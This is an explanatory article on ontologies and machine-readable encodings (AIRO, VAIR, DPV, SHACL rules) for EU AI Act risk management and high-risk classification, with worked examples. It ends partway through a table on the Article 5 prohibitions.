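# Ontologies and machine-readable specifications for risk management and compliance under the EU AI Act

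## What does the EU AI Act require, and what would a machine-readable version of it be?

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on AI systems and on general-purpose AI models, the large models on which many such systems run. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions apply in stages ending in 2028. Its heaviest duties concern systems that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. These duties require extensive documentation, including risk analyses, technical files, database entries and impact assessments.

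Several research groups want to put this material, and parts of the law itself, into formal languages that software can search, combine and check. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) describes one such effort, which began in 2021 at the ADAPT Centre of Trinity College Dublin, while the Act was still a draft. An encoding is a legal category, requirement or duty written in a formal language.

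### Risk levels, providers and deployers

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the European Commission, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. It defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

The European Commission's *AI Act*, its public guide to the law, sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The highest level covers banned uses, nine by the Commission's count, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. High-risk systems include software that scores exams, sorts CVs or decides who gets a loan, and AI safety components in products such as surgical robots. Limited-risk systems are subject to transparency duties, such as telling people that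 they are talking to a machine. The rest pose minimal or no risk, and the Act sets almost no requirements for them apart from a general duty to support the AI literacy of staff.

The risk levels overlap. A high-risk system can also have transparency duties, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* warns businesses that these take effect earlier than the high-risk duties. A database that allowed only one "risk level" per system would therefore misrepresent the law.

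According to the European Commission's *Article 6*, a system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, such as a medical device, or the safety component of a product, that falls under one of the EU product laws in Annex I and needs a third-party conformity assessment. Or its use may be listed in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. A provider may conclude that an Annex III system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but must document that assessment. This exception does not apply to systems that profile people.

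The Act divides most duties between providers and deployers. According to the definitions listed by Germany's federal regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, a provider develops an AI system or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority for non-private purposes. If a bank ranks its job applicants with a tool sold by a software company, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

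Between them, the two owe the following for a high-risk system:

- Risk management (Article 9). The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them and take measures against them, in a process that the European Commission's *Article 9* calls continuous and iterative and that lasts as long as the system does.
- Data governance (Article 10). The data with which the provider trains, validates and tests the system must meet quality criteria.
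- Technical documentation (Article 11). The provider keeps a file that demonstrates compliance; the list of contents in the European Commission's *Annex IV* opens with the system's intended purpose, the provider's name and the version.
- Human oversight (Article 14). The provider designs the system so that people can monitor it and overrule it, and the deployer appoints competent people to do so.
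- Registration (Article 49). The provider enters itself and its Annex III system in an EU database, with some exceptions.
- Fundamental rights impact assessment, or FRIA (Article 27). Before first use, certain deployers must describe who will use the system and how, whom it could harm, and what they will do if it does.

The European Commission's *Article 27* limits that last duty to public bodies, private bodies that provide public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A private bank that uses AI must carry out an impact assessment for its credit-scoring tool, but ordinarily not for a tool that ranks job applicants.

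### The timetable and the 2026 amendment

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026, gives most of these dates:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on general-purpose AI models, governance and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules, including duties of transparency |
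| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems under Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products under Annex I |

The Act originally set the dates for high-risk systems at 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them by sixteen and twelve months respectively. According to its recitals, the technical standards meant to show providers how to meet the requirements were late, as were the common specifications and guidance that could have been used instead. Member states had also been slow to set up supervisory authorities. The legislators reasoned that keeping the old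 dates would have raised the cost of compliance too much.

Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council took its decision on 29 June. The amendment bears the date 8 July 2026, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline for Annex III systems. (The Parliament's timeline puts the adoption on 29 May, which the Official Journal contradicts.)

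Besides moving dates, the amendment added the ban on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, narrowed the definition of a safety component, and moved machinery out of the group of products to which the high-risk requirements apply directly. It also let more organisations process sensitive personal data to detect bias. Small and medium-sized firms, and now the somewhat larger "small mid-caps", may document their systems on a simplified form.

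It also settled how the rules apply to older products. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin comes under them only if its design changes substantially after that, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For a mass-produced system, the relevant date is when the first unit of that type and model reached the market. A provider therefore has reason to record a system's first date of sale and its history of design changes.

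As of December 2026, no provider has had to meet the high-risk requirements, so every trial of an encoding against them has taken place before compliance was mandatory.

### Triples and queries

The formal languages in question come from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the body that sets technical standards for the web. The basic one is RDF, the Resource Description Framework. It breaks information into statements of the form subject, relation, object. Each such statement is a triple. Here are four about an invented tool called CVRanker:

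```
ex:CVRanker  rdf:type        ex:AISystem .
ex:CVRanker  ex:hasPurpose   ex:CandidateRanking .
ex:CVRanker  ex:hasProvider  ex:AcmeSoftware .
ex:CVRanker  ex:hasRisk      ex:LowRankingOfWomen .
```

In English, this means that CVRanker is an AI system, its purpose is to rank candidates, Acme Software provides it, and it carries a risk of ranking women too low. The risk is realistic. *Employment*, a set of worked examples from the European Commission, mentions low rankings for candidates of one gender as a possible effect of such a tool.

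The prefix "ex:" abbreviates a web address, so that each name is unique across the whole web and not only within one file. This is RDF's main practical difference from a spreadsheet. Suppose a bank that uses the tool publishes a triple of its own:

```
ex:NorthBank  ex:uses  ex:CVRanker .
```

Because the bank's file uses Acme's identifier for CVRanker, software can combine it with Acme's file without conversion and recognize that both refer to the same tool. If Acme later records a new risk, a search of the combined data will show that North Bank uses the affected tool. If the bank had instead typed "CV Ranker v2" into a field of its own, a person would have had to match the two entries.

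To search RDF data, one writes a query in SPARQL. A query is a pattern of triples with blanks in it, and a question mark introduces each blank. This one looks for systems that rank candidates, together with their providers:

```
SELECT ?system ?provider
WHERE {
  ?system  ex:hasPurpose   ex:CandidateRanking .
  ?system  ex:hasProvider  ?provider .
}
```

The software finds every way to fill the blanks that produces triples already in the data. Here there is only one, so the answer is a table with one row, containing CVRanker and Acme Software. The query would be the same if the data contained ten thousand systems.

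A query for *recruitment* tools, however, would find nothing, because no triple connects ranking candidates with recruitment. An ontology supplies such connections. It is a formal list of the kinds of things in a field and the relations between them, and the usual language for it is OWL, the Web Ontology Language, in which the Dublin group wrote its AI Risk Ontology, AIRO. An ontology for the example could state that candidate ranking is a recruitment purpose, and could define a hiring tool like this:

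$$\text{HiringTool} \equiv \text{AISystem} \sqcap \exists\,\text{hasPurpose}.\text{RecruitmentPurpose}$$

The formula defines a hiring tool as any AI system with at least one recruitment purpose. A program called a reasoner infers from this definition and the triples that CVRanker is a hiring tool, without anyone having to enter that fact. If Acme's next product also ranks candidates, the reasoner will classify it as a hiring tool too.

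### What happens when a fact is missing

None of the triples is about human oversight. Whether software treats this omission as a problem depends on the language the requirement is written in.

If the ontology states in OWL that every AI system has at least one oversight measure, and the data list none for CVRanker, a reasoner will infer that CVRanker has an unnamed one instead of reporting an error. This is because OWL makes the open-world assumption, which treats data as incomplete and a missing statement as unknown rather than false. The reasoner detects a contradiction only if the data also entail that CVRanker has no such measure.

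This is a sensible way to treat information scattered over the web, and a poor way to check a form. For checking there is SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language. A SHACL "shape" sets conditions that a given set of data must meet:

```
ex:OversightShape
    rdf:type        sh:NodeShape ;
    sh:targetClass  ex:AISystem ;
    sh:property [
        sh:path      ex:hasOversightMeasure ;
        sh:minCount  1
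    ] .
```

The shape applies to everything that the data describe as an AI system, and it requires at least one triple with the relation "has oversight measure". Run against the data above, it produces a report that CVRanker fails, with the name of the missing relation. Add one triple, and it passes:

```
ex:CVRanker  ex:hasOversightMeasure  ex:RecruiterReview .
```

SHACL and OWL also differ in how they handle surplus facts. Suppose a system may have only one provider, but the data name two, Acme Software and Beta Systems. A SHACL shape with a maximum of one provider reports a violation, while an OWL reasoner concludes that Acme and Beta are the same company, unless a further statement rules that out. This can happen in practice because, under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system can take over the role of provider from the original provider.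 A file would name both if the new provider was added and the old one was never removed.

SHACL checks only the recorded data. The data would also pass the shape above if the entry read "ex:ToBeDecided". A stricter shape could require a named person, a job title and a date, and could reject any measure outside an approved list, but it couldn't establish whether a recruiter at North Bank ever overrules the ranking. An inspector would have to check that. The shape also doesn't apply to a tool that nobody recorded as an AI system, so the check would miss it.

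### Facts, categories and duties

"A machine-readable AI Act" can mean quite different things, and claims about what software can check are hard to assess unless the reader knows which one is meant.

The least ambitious project records facts about AI systems. The opening items of Annex IV (purpose, provider, version) can be written as triples almost word for word, and the law mainly determines which facts to record. Some entries are less objective than they look, though. Anyone can verify that Acme provides CVRanker, but "CVRanker carries a risk of ranking women too low" is an assessment, and two competent assessors might list different risks for the same tool.

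Legal categories such as "high-risk system" or "provider" are harder to encode, because the encoding has to reproduce the conditions under which the law applies them. In its examples on hiring, the European Commission classes a tool that scores and ranks candidates as high-risk. It exempts a tool that extracts information from CVs and organises it in a database that recruiters can search. Both tools process CVs for employers, but only the first has a material impact on who gets selected. An encoding needs either a way to work out whether a tool has that impact from other facts or a person to enter the answer.

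Even official texts leave the encoder with choices. The Commission's page says the CV organiser performs a narrow procedural task, which is exception (a) in Article 6(3), but cites exception (d), on preparatory tasks. The page's examples accompany the Commission's draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, open for consultation until 23 July 2026. The encoder must also decide whether the new prohibitions on intimate images and child sexual abuse material need one term or two in the vocabulary, because the Commission counts them as one banned practice, while the amendment gives them separate lettered points and Orrick counts two.

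A duty has a bearer, an action, conditions, often a deadline, and exceptions. Unlike a fact, it can hold even while it is being broken. A triple can state that North Bank has made an impact assessment, but neither a triple nor the shape above expresses the rule that North Bank must make one before it first uses the system, because it scores credit applicants, and must then notify the authority of the results and update the assessment when circumstances change.

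artificialintelligenceact.eu's *What the EU AI Act Means for Staffing Businesses* (2026) lists human oversight among the obligations that come with hiring tools. The oversight shape checks for human oversight but does not encode the duty, because it doesn't specify who bears it or when it begins. The shape would report a failure today, although the duty begins only on 2 December 2027. It would report the same failure for a spam filter, for which the Act requires no human oversight. A programmer could fix both defects by adding conditions, but each one would move a little more of the law into the code, along with the risk of getting it wrong.

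### The case for formal vocabularies

Golpayegani and colleagues argue that a machine-readable version is worth building because of the kind of information involved. Risk management and technical documentation alone require a provider to maintain, query and share large volumes of it. This information changes as the system, its components and the context of use change. The law changes too. The group worked through seven successive texts of the Act between April 2021 and July 2024, the 2026 amendment followed, and the Commission can revise the list of high-risk uses without new legislation. Suppliers, providers, deployers and authorities also have to share the information, so they need to mean the same thing by the same word. The group points out that even the standards written to support the Act do not always define terms as the Act does.

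Several provisions depend on organisations sharing information. A deployer's impact assessment must consider what the provider has disclosed about the system. When a new company takes over as provider, the original one must usually hand over documentation and describe known limitations and failure modes. The amendment rewrote Article 77 so that bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority. The European Union specified that they should receive it in a "machine-readable format".

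That phrase is only weak support for ontologies, because Article 77 names no particular format and many people would call an ordinary spreadsheet machine-readable. Golpayegani and colleagues use a stricter standard than the law does, reserving the term for data whose meaning, as well as layout, is explicit to software. They therefore describe a catalogue of 1,725 AI risks from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as not machine-readable, although it comes as a spreadsheet file.

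Other parts of the amendment favour forms. It provides for simplified documentation for smaller firms, keeps the plan for an official impact assessment questionnaire with an automated tool, and deletes two items from the information providers must register about Annex III systems they consider exempt. A firm with one hiring tool can fill in a form and will gain little from an ontology. The proponents' argument for ontologies is much stronger for a provider with hundreds of customers, or an authority that receives files from thousands of firms. But it still assumes that the parties will adopt common identifiers and a common vocabulary, which the Act does not require.

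## How does an ontology describe an AI system and its risks?

The Dublin group proposes AIRO, the AI Risk Ontology, as the common vocabulary. Golpayegani and colleagues count only 56 classes (kinds of things), 61 object properties (relations between things) and three data properties, which attach a plain value such as a date. A companion, the Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR), supplies specific terms for these classes. For example, AIRO has a class for purposes, and VAIR lists 118 purposes.

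### The two halves of AIRO

One half of AIRO describes a use of an AI system, the other half describes risks, and the relation "has risk" connects them. AIRO describes uses because the Act mostly classifies systems by how people use them. For example, the same face recognition software could unlock a phone or lead to a driver losing his contract.

The first half relies mainly on five concepts. The right-hand column applies them to Proctify, an exam-proctoring tool that the group invented as a test case.

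| Concept | Meaning | Proctify |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | The sector of use | Education |
| Purpose | The end goal | Detecting prohibited behaviour during tests |
| Capability | What the technology does to reach that goal | Facial recognition |
| Deployer | Who uses the system under their own authority | A university |
| Subject | Whom the system affects | Students, and anyone else in the room |

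The group's SHACL rules for sorting systems into risk categories draw on the same five concepts.

AIRO has separate classes for an AI system's provider, deployer and user. In the case of Proctify, a company called AIEduX provides the system, a university deploys it, and an instructor uses it. Other classes cover the place of use, the technique (here deep learning), the components, and the form in which the system reaches the market, such as software or a service. AIRO usually follows the Act's definitions, though not for risk itself. For terms the Act does not define, it often borrows definitions from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and links each one to its source.

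VAIR began as part of AIRO. *AIRO* (Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis, 2022) presented a single ontology of 276 classes, which became hard to manage as it grew. The group then moved the specific terms into VAIR, which now has 402 classes. This division suits the Act, because the list of high-risk uses changed from draft to draft while the core concepts hardly did. The group kept some purposes that legislators had dropped from Annex III, so a purpose can appear in VAIR without being high-risk under the Act.

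VAIR covers the causes of harm far better than the harms. It has 44 risk sources, from data poisoning to incompetent staff, but only four consequences and five impacts, and it has no list of risks at all. The impacts in *VAIR (Vocabulary of AI Risks)* (Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis) are overreliance, effects on wellbeing, distorted behaviour, physical injury and psychological harm, so unfair dismissal is missing. *Semantic Frameworks to Support the EU AI Act's Risk Management and Documentation* (Golpayegani, 2025) explains that AIRO describes a harm by whom it affects and in what area, and VAIR's areas include the right to non-discrimination. A provider therefore makes up its own name for the harm and attaches a standard area to it. An authority could search many providers' files for effects on non-discrimination, but could search for unfair dismissals only if the providers had all chosen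 the same name.

### Three definitions of risk

The Act and ISO define risk differently. The Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm, and the rest of the text shows that this mainly means harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. ISO 31073, a standard vocabulary for risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", where the objectives are the organisation's own, and notes that the effect can be positive. The possibility that a rival takes half of Proctify's customers is therefore a risk to AIEduX under ISO's definition but not under the Act's. A false accusation of cheating is the kind of harm the Act is meant to address, but it matters under ISO's definition only if it affects the organisation's objectives.

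AIRO defines risk in a third way, as a "state of uncertainty associated with an AI system" that could cause harm and is described by its sources, consequences, impacts, likelihood and severity. It takes the restriction to harm from the Act and the descriptive elements from ISO. The Act's definition alone would have let the ontology record each harm's probability and severity, but not its cause.

The same disagreement explains why AIRO distinguishes consequences from impacts. A consequence is the direct outcome of a risk, and it may never affect anyone outside the organisation. An impact is the effect of that consequence on individuals, groups, society or the environment. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had objected that the ISO standards define risk from the organisation's perspective and leave out the people whom the Act protects. Because AIRO has a separate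 class for impacts, it is easy to see that a provider's record is missing the impact if it lists only "accuracy falls".

The separation is not strict, however. *AIRO (AI Risk Ontology)*, the ontology's documentation, classifies every impact as a consequence, so a search for consequences will also return impacts once a reasoner has processed the data.

### Proctify, from risk source to student

Proctify monitors students through their webcams during online exams. One component extracts head position, gaze direction and facial landmarks. A model that AIEduX trained on its own dataset then detects suspicious behaviour, such as looking away from the screen or leaving the room. If it detects any, an alarm appears on the instructor's screen, and the instructor decides how to respond. Golpayegani designed the case with researchers from the Joint Research Centre who had experience building facial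 analysis systems and assessing them legally. *AI Cards* (2024), which proposes a format for documenting AI systems, also uses the case as its worked example.

Golpayegani and colleagues' published listing for Proctify contains one risk (inaccuracy for people with darker skin) and one control (bias testing). The chain below adds plausible links between them. The prefixes "airo:" and "vair:" mark terms from the two ontologies, and "ex:modifies" is shorthand for the link between a control and what it acts on.

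```
ex:TooFewDarkerFaces   rdf:type                     vair:UnrepresentativeTrainingData .
ex:TooFewDarkerFaces   airo:isRiskSourceFor         ex:DarkerSkinErrors .
ex:Proctify            airo:hasRisk                 ex:DarkerSkinErrors .
ex:DarkerSkinErrors    airo:hasConsequence          ex:FalseAlarm .
ex:FalseAlarm          airo:hasImpact               ex:WrongfulAccusation .
ex:WrongfulAccusation  airo:hasImpactOnStakeholder  vair:Student .
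ex:WrongfulAccusation  airo:hasImpactOnArea         vair:RightToNondiscrimination .
ex:WrongfulAccusation  airo:hasSeverity             ex:Serious .
ex:BiasTesting         ex:modifies                  ex:DarkerSkinErrors .
ex:InstructorReview    ex:modifies                  ex:FalseAlarm .
```

The training data contain too few darker faces, which creates a risk that the model will misjudge students with darker skin. The direct outcome would be a false alarm, which does little damage unless the instructor believes it, in which case a student faces a wrongful accusation. Of the two controls, bias testing can expose the inaccuracy before AIEduX sells the tool, and the instructor's review can stop a false alarm from leading to an accusation. ISO 31073 describes only controls on risks, whereas in AIRO a control can also act on a source, a consequence or an impact.

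The links from controls to risks are easy to leave out. The printed listing attaches both the risk and the control to Proctify itself, so the data show that the tool has both, but not that the control addresses the risk. A reader can guess the link when there is one of each, but not when there are ten risks and six controls.

### Uber's ID check and VioGén

The group also modelled two real systems from AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents. One, Uber's Real Time ID, compared drivers' faces with their accounts to make sure nobody else was driving under their names. Drivers it failed to recognise twice in a row lost their contracts and their driver and vehicle licences. Several reported failures involved drivers from ethnic minorities.

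VioGén helps the Spanish police decide which victims of gender violence need protection. It uses the victim's answers to a questionnaire to estimate how likely the same perpetrator is to attack again. Officers may raise the score, but an external audit by the Eticas Foundation found that in most cases they trusted it despite warning signs.

In 2022 Golpayegani and colleagues broke the two cases down as follows:

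| | Uber | VioGén, first risk | VioGén, second risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Bias in training the algorithm | Poor input data | Not recorded |
| Risk | Inaccuracy for minority drivers | Inaccurate predictions | Automation bias (trusting the machine too much) |
| Consequence | The system fails to identify some of them | A victim at risk stays unprotected | Officers leave a wrong score unchanged |
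| Impact | Unfair dismissal | Assault on the victim | Assault on the victim |
| Severity | Not recorded | Critical | Critical |
| Control | Manual review | Officers can change the score | Not recorded |

"Not recorded" means that the group found no information in its sources. Uber may well have assessed how severe a wrongful dismissal would be.

The first VioGén column lists officers' ability to correct the score as the control for inaccurate predictions. The second column lists the risk that they don't correct it. Software that only checks whether a control is listed would still treat the first risk as covered.

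Deciding where in the chain a problem belongs also takes judgement. Inaccurate predictions and overreliance on the machine are both risks in the VioGén model, but in VAIR inaccurate predictions are a risk source and overreliance is an impact. Each choice is defensible, but a search for risks will miss any problem that another provider has entered as a source.

### Article 9, step by step

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to take several steps. AIRO and VAIR can record something for each of them.

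- Identify the known and foreseeable risks. The data can hold each risk with its source, consequence and impact. AIRO also has a class for misuse, since the provider must consider foreseeable uses that it did not intend. VAIR's risk sources can serve as a checklist, but no check of the data will reveal a risk that nobody thought of.
- Estimate them. AIRO allows for a likelihood at every point in the chain and a severity for consequences and impacts. VAIR lists no levels for either. One provider may write "critical" and another "4 out of 5", and software cannot compare the two until somebody agrees on a scale.
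- Evaluate them, including those that come to light after the system is on the market. This means comparing each estimate with a criterion. Golpayegani, who used ISO standards to work out what information Article 9 calls for, includes the provider's risk criteria in the list. The data can hold the criterion, the result and the date, which would show whether the provider looked again after an incident.
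- Adopt measures. VAIR's 20 controls include bias detection, logging and overriding the system's output. Article 9 prefers removing a risk by design to mitigating it afterwards. AIRO's definition of a control covers detecting, mitigating and eliminating, so a provider that records which of these each control does could list the risks that it merely detects.
- Judge what risk remains. The remaining risk can go into the data as a further risk with its own likelihood and severity, along with the provider's verdict that it is acceptable.
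- Test the system, against metrics and thresholds that the provider has set in advance. Proctify's data include the precision of its alarms (the share that are justified), their recall (the share of suspicious behaviour that sets one off) and a score that combines the two. Going by their names, all three figures cover students as a whole, although the one recorded risk concerns students with darker skin.

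All of this information describes results, but Article 9 requires a continuing process. Golpayegani deliberately left information about processes out of the requirements for the ontologies, so a complete file does not show how much work went into it. In 2022 Golpayegani and colleagues suggested adding timestamps to risk information so that a provider can follow how a risk changes. The timestamps would at least show whether anyone had updated the file since the system's launch.

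### What queries can and cannot find

Once the chain is in the data, a provider or an authority can search it for gaps. This query finds every risk that has no control:

```
SELECT ?system ?risk
WHERE {
  ?system  airo:hasRisk  ?risk .
  FILTER NOT EXISTS { ?control  ex:modifies  ?risk . }
}
```

The FILTER line discards any risk that has a matching control in the data. With the VioGén table in this form, the query would correctly return automation bias, because the police had a rule allowing officers to change the score but the model contains no control to make them use it. But the query also returns any risk whose only control acts on the risk's source or consequence, so a usable version would have to search the whole chain.

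A similar query for impacts with no stated severity would return the unfair dismissals at Uber. Both queries treat a missing statement as a gap, as a SHACL shape would.

No query can determine whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Suppose AIEduX retrains its model, and false alarms then occur in one exam out of 200 for students with lighter skin and one out of 150 for students with darker skin. If AIEduX had set its own limit at one in 100, software can confirm that the tool meets it for both groups, but not that the limit was reasonable. That depends on how much a false accusation hurts a student, what the university does after an alarm, and what the alternatives to Proctify are. The Act contains no figure for any of this. The data can at most record who accepted the risk, when and on what grounds, so that an inspector would know whom to question.

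### Tests of the ontologies

Ontology builders commonly start from competency questions, which the finished ontology must be able to answer. Golpayegani drew hers from the Act and the ISO standards. The questions on documentation fall into nine groups, and those in the risk group cover each risk's source, whom it affects, the measures in place and the risk that remains after them. She then checked that AIRO had the classes and relations to answer the questions, and that VAIR had all the terms needed to describe the high-risk uses in Annex III. She did not assess whether VAIR is complete for any other purpose. This kind of test can show that an ontology falls short of its specification, but it cannot reveal a mistake in the specification, because the questions and the ontology rest on the same reading of the law.

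Golpayegani also ran two reasoners, FaCT++ and HermiT, to check for contradictions. An ontology passes easily if it contains few statements that could clash, and AIRO leaves many things open on purpose. Some relations can connect things of any kind, and some classes may overlap. The documentation gives "hardware platform" as the kind of thing that "is used within locality" points to, which looks like a copying error. If the ontology file has the same error, a reasoner will infer that an exam hall is a piece of hardware. It will report a contradiction only if another statement rules out a place being hardware.

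The OntOlogy Pitfall Scanner, or OOPS!, searches for common design errors. Most of the remaining warnings concerned deliberate choices, such as the missing restrictions on relations, and one was a false alarm. Golpayegani could not scan the final versions because the service was unavailable in September 2024. Both ontologies received full marks from a related tool, FOOPS!, for being findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A vocabulary could meet these criteria and still misrepresent the Act, because they concern how well it is published.

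The three modelled cases come closest to a trial of AIRO. Golpayegani and colleagues looked for systems that were very likely high-risk, came from different sectors and caused different kinds of harm, chose real ones with enough public documentation alongside one they invented, and encoded them all by hand. The cases show that AIRO can express the main facts about three quite different systems, and they exposed gaps in what is publicly known about two of them. But the encoders had built the ontology themselves, and inventing one of the systems made the trial weaker. Nobody tested whether two people would produce the same chain for the same system, and given the differences between VAIR and the VioGén model, they might well not. Nobody measured how long a provider's staff would need, or whether they would keep the data current as the product changed. Golpayegani and colleagues acknowledge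 that they used a limited set of illustrative examples, and they cite reuse by other researchers and by companies as complementary evidence.

### The Data Privacy Vocabulary

AIRO and VAIR remain available on their own, but many of their concepts are now also part of a larger vocabulary, the Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV). DPV is developed by a W3C community group and originally covered the processing of personal data, mainly under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). AIRO had already borrowed six classes from it. When the Dublin researchers raised the overlap, the group agreed to widen its scope to AI and reorganised DPV into modules called extensions. It then accepted concepts from AIRO and VAIR into the extensions on risk, technology, AI and the AI Act, the first time it had taken in a major outside resource.

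DPV is useful because one vocabulary can cover several laws. The webcam video in Proctify is personal data under the GDPR and input data under the AI Act, so the university can describe it once and use the description for both laws.

Version 2.3 of the AI Act extension, *EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act)* (Golpayegani, February 2026), defines terms for kinds of AI system, capabilities, risk levels, types of data, roles, documents and statuses such as "available on the EU market". Some of its distinctions are finer than AIRO's. For example, it separates the human oversight measures that a provider builds into a system from those left to the deployer. The extension is not a W3C standard and is not on track to become one.

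A table in the document shows coverage article by article and lists only the definitions in Article 3 as fully covered. The extension has labels for prohibited and high-risk systems, but concepts for the criteria are still planned. For risk management under Article 9, the document lists concepts from several parts of DPV, and more are planned, along with guidance on how to use them.

The extension uses the Act's definition of risk, which is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. This is a narrower form of DPV's general concept of risk. In AIRO, an uncertainty that could cause harm is a risk even before anyone has estimated it, so a provider that moves its data from AIRO to the extension has more reason to record both probability and severity.

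The risk levels fit the law less well. The extension makes "transparency required" a level within "not high-risk". But an emotion recognition system can be high-risk and also subject to the duty to inform the people exposed to it. Recording both facts with these terms would mean entering the system as both high-risk and not high-risk.

Version 2.3 also predates the 2026 amendment by five months and uses the original definition of a safety component, which the legislators have since narrowed.

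## Can rules decide whether a system is prohibited or high-risk?

The DPV extension still lacks the criteria for prohibited and high-risk systems, but the Dublin group has written them as separate rules. Software applies these rules to system descriptions written in AIRO and VAIR and reports which point of the Act, if any, each system matches.

Misclassifying a system is expensive whether the classification is too lenient or too strict. As Golpayegani notes, a company that provides or uses a prohibited system risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, and one that wrongly treats a high-risk system as exempt risks up to €15 million or 3%. A company that classifies a system too strictly pays for documentation the Act doesn't require, or drops a lawful product.

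### Five questions for Annex III

*To Be High-Risk, or Not To Be* (Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis, 2023) reduces the list of high-risk uses in Annex III to five questions about the domain, purpose, capability, deployer and AI subject. These are the same five concepts that describe Proctify.

Golpayegani found the five concepts by manually marking the decisive terms in each of Annex III's 25 entries, grouping them, and looking for the smallest set of concepts that still distinguished every entry from the others. She repeated this on five successive texts of the Act, from the Commission's proposal of April 2021 to the final version of July 2024. The entries changed considerably, but the same five concepts were enough to distinguish them each time.

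Her final table contains 28 patterns, because three entries needed two each. Purpose matters most, since every pattern specifies particular purposes except those for biometric identification and lie detection. The deployer matters in 15 patterns, mostly on policing, migration and education, and the capability matters in only seven. The pattern for tools that screen job applications applies regardless of who uses the tool or what technology it contains.

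The five concepts are enough only in the sense that they distinguish the entries from one another, which is easier than separating high-risk uses from all others. The group could also coin as many purposes as it needed. The entry on critical infrastructure has twelve, including "Serving Safety Function In Operation Of The Supply Of Water". Deciding whether that phrase fits a particular pump controller is most of the legal work. The finding still gives a provider a short list of facts to establish before asking a lawyer.

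Fitting a legal sentence into five slots can also change its scope. The entry that covers Proctify concerns tests "in the context of or within" educational institutions, but Golpayegani's pattern requires the deployer to be such an institution. If a university hires a testing company that runs Proctify under its own authority, the pattern no longer matches, though the Act arguably still applies. The pattern for biometric identification is too broad because it accepts any purpose. A phone's face unlock will match if somebody describes it as biometric identification, although Annex III excludes systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be.

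The five concepts do not cover the other route to high-risk status, through the product laws in Annex I. Golpayegani worked through two of those laws, on toys and medical devices, and needed a sixth concept for whether the AI is the product itself or a safety component. An AI toy is then described as a product for play by children under 14. Under the Act, the toy is high-risk only if it also needs a third-party conformity assessment, which has to be determined separately under the toy rules.

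### Point 6(e), from law to code

Point 6(e) of Annex III covers systems that profile people in the course of detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes. It applies when the police use such a system, when someone else uses it on their behalf, or when an EU body uses it to support them. Golpayegani translates this as follows:

| Concept | Accepted answers |
|---|---|
| Domain | Law enforcement |
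| Purpose | Detecting, investigating or prosecuting criminal offences |
| Capability | Profiling |
| Deployer | A law enforcement authority or its agent, or an EU institution, body, office or agency |
| AI subject | A natural person |

Translating the legal text into the table already involves choices. In the legal text, profiling is the system's purpose and the investigation is the setting, but the table records profiling as the capability and investigation as the purpose. The deployer row also omits the condition that an EU body must be supporting the police, and only the domain still implies it.

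Here is the SHACL shape in abridged form:

```
ex:AnnexIII-6e
    sh:targetClass  airo:AISystem ;
    sh:message      "High-risk: Annex III, point 6(e)" ;
    sh:not [ sh:and (
        [ sh:path airo:isAppliedWithinDomain ; sh:class vair:LawEnforcement ]
        [ sh:path airo:hasPurpose ;    sh:or ( ... three purposes ... ) ]
        [ sh:path airo:hasCapability ; sh:class vair:Profiling ]
        [ sh:path airo:isDeployedBy ;  sh:or ( ... police, EU bodies ... ) ]
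        [ sh:path airo:hasAISubject ;  sh:class vair:NaturalPerson ]
    ) ] .
```

Each line in the inner brackets tests one concept, and "sh:and" requires all five to hold. Golpayegani put "sh:not" around them so that a high-risk system fails the shape. SHACL software produces a detailed report only when data fail a shape, and she wanted the report to name the legal provision.

Suppose a police force uses a hypothetical tool called CaseScout to profile suspects in burglary cases. All five conditions hold, so the "sh:not" constraint fails and the validation report includes the message about point 6(e).

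Golpayegani also built a free web form on these shapes. The user chooses an answer to each of the five questions, and the form returns a verdict with a short report. The form's public page, ADAPT Centre's *Is My AI System High-Risk?*, warns that the form offers guidance, not legal advice, and that users must first rule out the prohibited practices themselves.

### What the prohibitions add

*Semantic Patterns of Prohibited AI Systems in the EU AI Act* (Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis, 2025) extends the method to the eight original prohibitions in Article 5. It drops the deployer, which was not needed to decide any of the cases, and adds the data that the system processes and the place where people use it. It also adds four concepts that together describe a harm: the consequence, the impact, its severity and the people affected.

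| Point | Main conditions in the pattern | Depends on a risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive capability; impaired decisions; severe harm | Yes |
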